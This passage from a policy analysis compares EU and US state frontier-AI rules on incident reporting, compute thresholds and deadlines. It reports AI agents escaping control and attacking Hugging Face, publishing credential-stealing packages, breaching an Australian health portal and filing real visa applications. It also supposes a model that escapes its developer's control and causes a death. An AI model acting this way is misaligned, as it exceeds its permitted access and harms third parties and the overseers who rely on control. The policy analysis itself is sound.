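Another reason for doubt is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the main model was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Herbosch answers that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Because the definition covers indirect causes, Sol's involvement could make the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part. The argument is reasonable, but it would not apply to an attack carried out only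 by internal models.

In the RubyGems incident, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to a public code library for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI could argue that an attempt is not a serious breach, and the Code doesn't make clear whether near misses count.

Developers can be slow to tell victims about an incident. In June, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian health scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then e-mailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

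If the breach was serious enough to be reportable under the Code, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office within five days of discovering it. The Act's definition doesn't say where the harm must occur, but a company could argue that a breach in Australia has too little to do with the EU. Even a prompt report to the AI Office might not have reached the Australian government. California's reporting duty was even less help to Australia, since there was no known injury and SB 53 doesn't mention sharing reports with foreign governments.

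Some companies have disclosed incidents that they probably had no duty to report under these laws. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two months. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although no federal statute clearly requires this. The task force is now designing a process for these disclosures.

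### The Commission's questions

In October 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk reported in November that the Office asked, among other things, how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. Since the Office asked for the number, it probably didn't think the companies' earlier reports had given a full count.

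These requests relied on the Commission's general investigative powers, not on the duty to report incidents. The Commission can therefore ask about an event that doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident, but it won't know to ask unless it already suspects that something happened.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc wrote that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission may focus on whether the companies adequately assessed the risks of their internal research. That duty is separate from the duty to report incidents on time. The companies could respond that the Act exempts research.

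### Reporting near misses

California may widen its definition. Executive Order N-9-26 tells state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and testing, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. The EU requires companies to analyse the causes of their own incidents but doesn't require an outside investigation.

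The main objection is the number of reports this could produce. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining that many incidents. If developers reported 20,000 a year, a state agency would receive about 55 a day, and its staff could easily miss the important ones.

Herbosch would limit reports of near misses to those that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. That would reduce the number of reports, but developers would have to make the same kind of judgement that makes the states' deception category so uncertain. LawAI prefers a list of observable events, such as the theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would then have to tell California about both the disabled log and the stolen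 weights in the examples above, as long as the stolen model was unreleased. But if agents get around minor controls every day, this list could also produce thousands of reports, so the state would probably have to specify which controls matter.

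## Whether a common threshold matters when the duties differ

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American and South Korean one. An obvious reform would be to make them equal, but the effect would depend on the duties each threshold triggers, which differ in timing and content.

### One run under every law

Suppose a company had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year but has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Thirty days before training starts, it commits to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples. Its staff use the model from day 90, and it releases the model in the EU and all three states on day 180. The company has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. On day 200, it learns that the model escaped the company's control and caused a death, though nobody else is in danger.

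| Day | Event or deadline | Who learns something | What they learn | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Company commits to the run | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | |
| −16 | EU notice | European Commission | Expected compute and the method of estimating it | 2025 |
| 0 | Training starts; state frameworks due | Public | How the company manages catastrophic risk | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 |
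| 0 to 180 | Ownership statements | New York and Illinois officials; the public sees who has filed | Company's identity, owners and contacts | 2027 |
| 3 | Total passes 10^25; EU systemic-risk duties begin | Nobody | Nothing | 2025 |
| 19 | Last day to send the EU framework | AI Office | Risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts | 2025 |
| 29 | Total passes 10^26 | Nobody | Nothing | |
| 87 | Training ends | Nobody | Nothing | |
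| 90 | Internal use starts; Illinois auditor due | Nobody yet | Nothing until the audit report | Illinois 2028 |
| 90 to 181 | First quarterly summary after internal use starts | State agencies | Summary of risks from internal use | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 |
| 180 | Release; transparency reports due | Public | Summary of the model's risk assessments | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 |
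| 180 | EU Model Report, or an interim version | AI Office | Full safety case, or the main reasons for release | 2025 |
| 201 | Last day for a delayed Model Report | AI Office | Full test results | 2025 |
| 203 | Incident reports in two states | New York and Illinois officials | Short account of the death | 2027 |
| 210 | EU incident report | AI Office | Fuller account, with updates to follow | 2025 |
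| 215 | California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Short account of the death | 2026 |
| About 363 | Six-monthly update, if still required | AI Office | New evidence about the model | 2025 |

If training started on 1 March 2027, every duty in the table would apply on the day shown except the Illinois framework and audit duties, which would begin on 1 January 2028 (day 306).

The Commission hears about the run 196 days before the public gets any required information about the model. California officials get their first information about it at least 106 days after the Commission does. If the quarterly filing date falls on day 89, their first summary of internal use could arrive on day 181, a day after customers get the model.

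Nobody has to file anything on day 29, when total compute passes 10^26, because the state frameworks were due when training started. At release, the public can briefly know more than the AI Office on some points, because a reader in California gets a summary of the test results on day 180, while the AI Office may have only an interim report until day 201.

The company needs its ownership statements on day 0 if it trains the model in New York or Illinois, but only by day 180 if it sells access there. The text published by the New York State Senate also covers operating a model "in part" in the state, so the deadline might move up to day 90 if staff use the model in a New York office.

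South Korea's science ministry has not set a date for its safety results, and no US federal law requires a filing at any point in the calendar. Even a shared threshold does little to align deadlines. New York and California use the same compute figure and essentially the same definition of an incident, but New York's deadline for reporting the death on day 200 comes 12 days before California's.

### How many models are above each threshold

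The CSIS figures for May 2026 cover notable models then on the market, with three above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a longer list of 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25, including older ones such as the original GPT-4. It estimated compute for 25 of them and put only two above 10^26: Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25.

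The two counts disagree about individual models. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, whereas CSIS puts it above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is above 10^26 on Epoch's list but is not among CSIS's three. Epoch inferred GPT-4.5's compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates made this way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, also includes the threshold.

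Forecasters expect much larger numbers soon. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment in the largest training clusters levels off | About 10 | 61 |
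| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

With three known models in May 2026, even the conservative scenario looks high for 2027. But outsiders can't estimate the compute used to train many recent models, so part of the shortfall may be due to missing data. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, while a regulator might count them separately.

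The median scenario assumes that the compute used for the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds represents about 18 months of growth. Regulators will soon have to deal with many more models under either threshold unless lawmakers raise it.

### Moving every threshold to 10^26

If the EU had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, it would have excluded 23 of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch's list. The 23 include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1-405B, both models from the French company Mistral, and all four Chinese models (GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra). The eight models without estimates all came from OpenAI or Google, so only American companies would have remained. The Commission could still have designated the excluded models individually, but it would have had no notices from their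 providers to alert it to them.

For the company in the calendar, only the start of the EU's systemic-risk duties would change, from day 3 to day 29. Its notice would still be due on day −16, because it would still know on day −30 that it would pass the threshold. The contents of every document would also stay the same.

The change would matter more to a company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would no longer have to send the EU a notice or a Model Report, and the three states would still require no safety report on that model. This would reduce the burden on smaller developers, including European ones. But it would also end the only compulsory safety reports on CSIS's fifteen models, without giving any American state new information.

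Authorities using the same threshold could still count a model's compute differently, because the Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate private synthetic data and the state laws don't mention it. To agree on which models were covered, the authorities would also have to align their counting rules.

### Keeping the thresholds and aligning the duties

Now suppose the EU keeps its threshold at 10^25 and the states keep theirs at 10^26, but all adopt the same duties. Each authority gets a notice two weeks after the company commits, a full Model Report by release, quarterly summaries of internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The company also publishes its framework and a transparency report, as the states already require.

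In the calendar, California would learn of the run on day −16 instead of day 90 at the earliest. The Commission would gain quarterly summaries during internal use and learn of the death on day 203 instead of day 210. The company could prepare one set of documents and send it to everyone.

If the duties were aligned, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still fall outside the state laws, but EU law would require their providers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, which anyone in California could read. Aligning the duties would therefore reduce the effect of different thresholds, while a common threshold would leave the duties almost as different as they are now.

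| Example | Common threshold of 10^26, current duties | Current thresholds, common duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same as today | Same documents on the same days everywhere |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, same company | EU loses its filings on the model | EU keeps its filings; Americans can read the published ones |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $400 million | Full EU duties, light state duties, as today | Same gap, unless the states drop their revenue test |
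| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, unusually capable | No filings unless the Commission designates the model | Same |

The benefit depends on which duties the authorities choose. If the EU adopted the current state duties, it would lose the advance notice and the detailed Model Report. The authorities may be more likely to converge on lighter duties like these. CSIS finds that American bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions before they become law, and that most have moved towards narrow disclosure requirements. It suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly came to resemble it. A lighter common standard would be easier to agree on, but it would leave at least one authority with less information than it has now.

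### The case for a common number

A common threshold would save developers little work in counting compute, although the simplest argument for one is that each developer could make a single count for every jurisdiction. A developer already keeps a running total, and comparing it with two thresholds instead of one takes no extra work. Most of the saving would come from common rules on what to count.

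A common threshold would also give regulators one set of models to discuss, but the different thresholds already allow them to check filings against each other. Any run above New York's 10^26 is also above the EU's 10^25, so if a company appeared on New York's list of filers but had sent no notice to Brussels, the Commission would know which company to ask. EU notices include the compute estimate, so the Commission can also see which models should be covered in New York. The main obstacle to these checks is that regulators keep most of this information confidential.

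Researchers could compare safety reports across regimes more easily if every regime covered the same models, because they now have to leave out those between 10^25 and 10^26. For models above 10^26, the comparison is already possible in principle, and differences in the reports' content and secrecy are a much bigger problem than the difference in scope.

A shared figure is more useful when lawmakers write new rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut used the same figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million, for whistleblower protections it passed this year. The ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and the anonymous reporting channels are due by 1 January 2027. A company that already knows its status in California can use the same answer in Connecticut.

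Lawmakers would also have to keep the numbers equal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider similar international thresholds and align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It would probably have to recommend 3 × 10^26 if Congress adopted that figure, but would only have to consider it if the EU did. In either case, the legislature would have to pass an amendment, while the European Commission could change its number by delegated act within months.

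### Different risks, revenues and reports

The strongest evidence against relying on a common threshold comes from CSIS, which compared six US state bills, the EU Code, a set of international company commitments, and a proposal from Anthropic. These nine frameworks largely agree that developers of frontier models should write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce the risks.

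The frameworks differ in which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how much harm is catastrophic. A common threshold would resolve only the difference in model size.

METR's comparison shows that the EU Code and the state laws cover different risks. The Code includes harmful manipulation, which the state laws don't. If tests showed that a model could mislead large numbers of voters, a signatory would have to address that in its Model Report but could leave it out of its California report. The state laws name murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without human oversight, and the Code has no separate category for them. A risk of 20 deaths in one incident is too small to count as catastrophic under California's definition but could still be significant under the Code.

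The revenue test produces an even larger difference. A frontier lab with revenue just below $500 million must give the EU full reports but the states very little, and changing the compute threshold would not affect that.

CSIS's finding of agreement also holds less well for reporting than for safety work. In the calendar, the documents due on day 180 could not replace each other. A California transparency report would not give the AI Office any random test samples, and publishing the full Model Report instead might reveal how the company's security works.

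The underlying tests are easier to reuse. Soon after SB 53 passed, the law firm Freshfields expected companies that already met the EU rules for general-purpose models to be well positioned for California's. A company can test a model for cyber abilities once and use the results in both reports, so much of the extra work is legal and administrative. The Commerce Department estimated that its survey, now lapsed, would take each company about 333 hours a year, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to answer one regulator's questions. A common threshold would save almost none of that time, because the company would still have to answer each regulator separately.

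California, New York and Illinois share a threshold, so their laws provide a small test of whether a common threshold matters. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws a de facto national standard but still tells developers to plan for differences in agencies, audits and whistleblower rules. The laws are similar mostly because legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's duties along with its threshold. Where they changed the duties, companies still need separate plans.

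### When a state accepts a federal standard

All three states have a procedure for letting a developer follow a federal standard instead of some or all of the state's own rules. The developer must first declare that it intends to do so.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the standard | Office of Emergency Services, which may do so by regulation | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which may do so by regulation | Emergency management agency, which must list qualifying standards on its website |
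| Incident reporting | Equivalent to the state's or stricter | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Standard must aim to assess, detect or mitigate it | Same | Must do so in ways equivalent to the Illinois Act |
| Independent audits | Not needed | Not needed | Equivalent to the state's or stricter |
| What the standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Copy of each report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time as the federal report | Not required |

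Illinois's clause is broader because it lets a federal standard replace the framework, the transparency reports and the audit as well as incident reports. It is also harder to satisfy because, according to Wilson Sonsini, the federal standard must match the state's duties on catastrophic risk and audits. That makes sense if a developer is going to rely on the federal standard for those duties too.

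Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a federal standard may have to include more auditing than Illinois requires. The federal standard must include audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, but Illinois's own audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency. On a literal reading, a federal law that copied the Illinois audit requirement word for word would not qualify.

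It is also unclear how much of the Act a qualifying standard would replace. A developer counts as complying with the Act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reads this as covering only the "corresponding requirements". On that reading, if the federal standard didn't cover ownership statements, the developer would still have to file one in Illinois. A developer could argue that meeting the whole federal standard satisfies the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's reading is safer, because it lifts a state duty only where a federal one replaces it.

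The clauses have had no practical effect yet. After New York's law passed, the law firm Davis Polk observed that developers had no federal incident-reporting standard to use, and Congress has not created one since. But the states can designate guidance documents as well as laws. The disclosure process that the White House task force is designing could therefore qualify in California and New York if its requirements were strict enough, but in Illinois only if it also required audits. The voluntary accord that companies signed in September includes external auditors, but a state would have to decide whether the accord is federal guidance and whether a voluntary promise can "require" an audit.

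None of the three clauses mentions a compute threshold. The states judge another government's rules by the duties those rules impose, so a federal standard could start at 10^27 and still qualify if its duties were good enough. A developer below 10^27 could then choose to meet the federal standard, because the clauses also accept "meeting the standards stated by" a law that doesn't bind it.

### Accepting another jurisdiction's report

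The state clauses cover only federal standards, so they don't let California accept a report written for the AI Office. Such an arrangement might work by applying the same test to the EU Code.

For the death in the calendar, the EU report would easily meet California's test. It is due on day 210, five days before California's deadline, and contains much more detail. If California accepted a copy, its officials would get more information sooner, and the company would write one fewer report. New York should refuse the EU report as a substitute because it would arrive a week after New York's deadline.

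Other incidents would give different results. The Code has no general duty to report a model that deceives its developer, so an EU report could not replace California's for that category. New York's 72-hour report would reach the AI Office quickly but would lack the analysis of causes that the Code requires. Because no regime is stricter on every point, a workable agreement would have to accept reports for particular kinds of incident instead of treating whole regimes as equivalent.

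New York's requirement to send a copy would be the most useful part to keep. Under California's clause, a developer could report only to a federal agency, and the state would depend on that agency to forward the report. The AI Act's confidentiality rules might prevent an EU authority from sharing a report, but the developer could send its own report to both authorities. The states already exempt incident reports from public records requests, so sending a copy need not make the report public.

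The EU Code would be harder to enforce. Under all three clauses, a developer that fails to meet its chosen federal standard also breaks state law. If the standard were the EU Code, a California court might have to decide whether a breach was "serious" under a voluntary document that does not define the word precisely. California could avoid this by keeping its own duty in force and accepting a copy of the EU report as one way to fulfil it.

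A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, comes closer to recognising EU rules. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths, that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on each model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the provision on codes of practice. It could also qualify by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency or complying with another state's similar framework.

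The bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, or $100 million in compute costs, and would accept the EU rules even though their threshold is ten times lower. The difference does no harm, because any model above 10^26 is also within the EU's presumption. The bill's weakness is that it would protect a company that promises to follow the EU rules, without requiring the company to give Illinois the resulting Model Report. The report could go only to EU regulators, and the people of Illinois might never see a summary. Accepting a foreign report in exchange for legal immunity also carries much higher stakes than accepting it in place of a four-item form.

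### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could regulate companies by their size or AI spending instead of choosing a better compute figure. Many of the duties in the calendar already concern the company more than any single model. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, and security, internal use and whistleblower channels depend on how the whole company works.

A trigger based on companies would also cover risks that a threshold for each model can miss. Suppose a company trains five models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. It has used 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no model is above the state threshold. A rule for companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would cover the company regardless of how it divided its compute. The company would have less reason to stop a run just below a threshold or argue about synthetic data.

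Some of California's own criteria support this approach. When the Legislature ordered the yearly review of its definitions, it asked for ones that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A listed company publishes its revenue in audited accounts, whereas outsiders can only estimate its training compute. The Legislature also wanted developers to know before training whether the law would cover them, which a threshold based on the previous year's revenue would allow.

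But company size is a poor guide to which model is dangerous. A small company might train a very capable model cheaply, and a large one might spend billions on AI that recommends films. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Regulators also can't tell from a company's size when a particular run will start, so an advance notice like the EU's would still need a trigger based on the model. The state laws use compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers have the most duties.

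Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is meant only as a first filter. It picks out models for closer review, and regulators then use tests and other evidence to decide which ones are dangerous. On that view, a threshold doesn't have to be very accurate, and a difference between 10^25 and 10^26 is tolerable as long as the review works.

This describes the EU system fairly well, since the Commission can exempt models above the threshold and designate models below it. Still, a threshold that captures too many models can overwhelm the staff who review them. If 103 to 306 models exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, the 36 people in the AI Office's model evaluation unit would have roughly three to eight models each. Some of those models will be old or withdrawn, but the unit would probably need more staff or a higher threshold.

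The reply works less well for the American states, where the filter alone decides which models are covered. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is harmless, and no official can add a dangerous model trained with less. CSIS recommends that US lawmakers consider creating a power like the Commission's to designate models directly. A state with that power could add a dangerous model or exempt a harmless one without waiting for its legislature to change the threshold.
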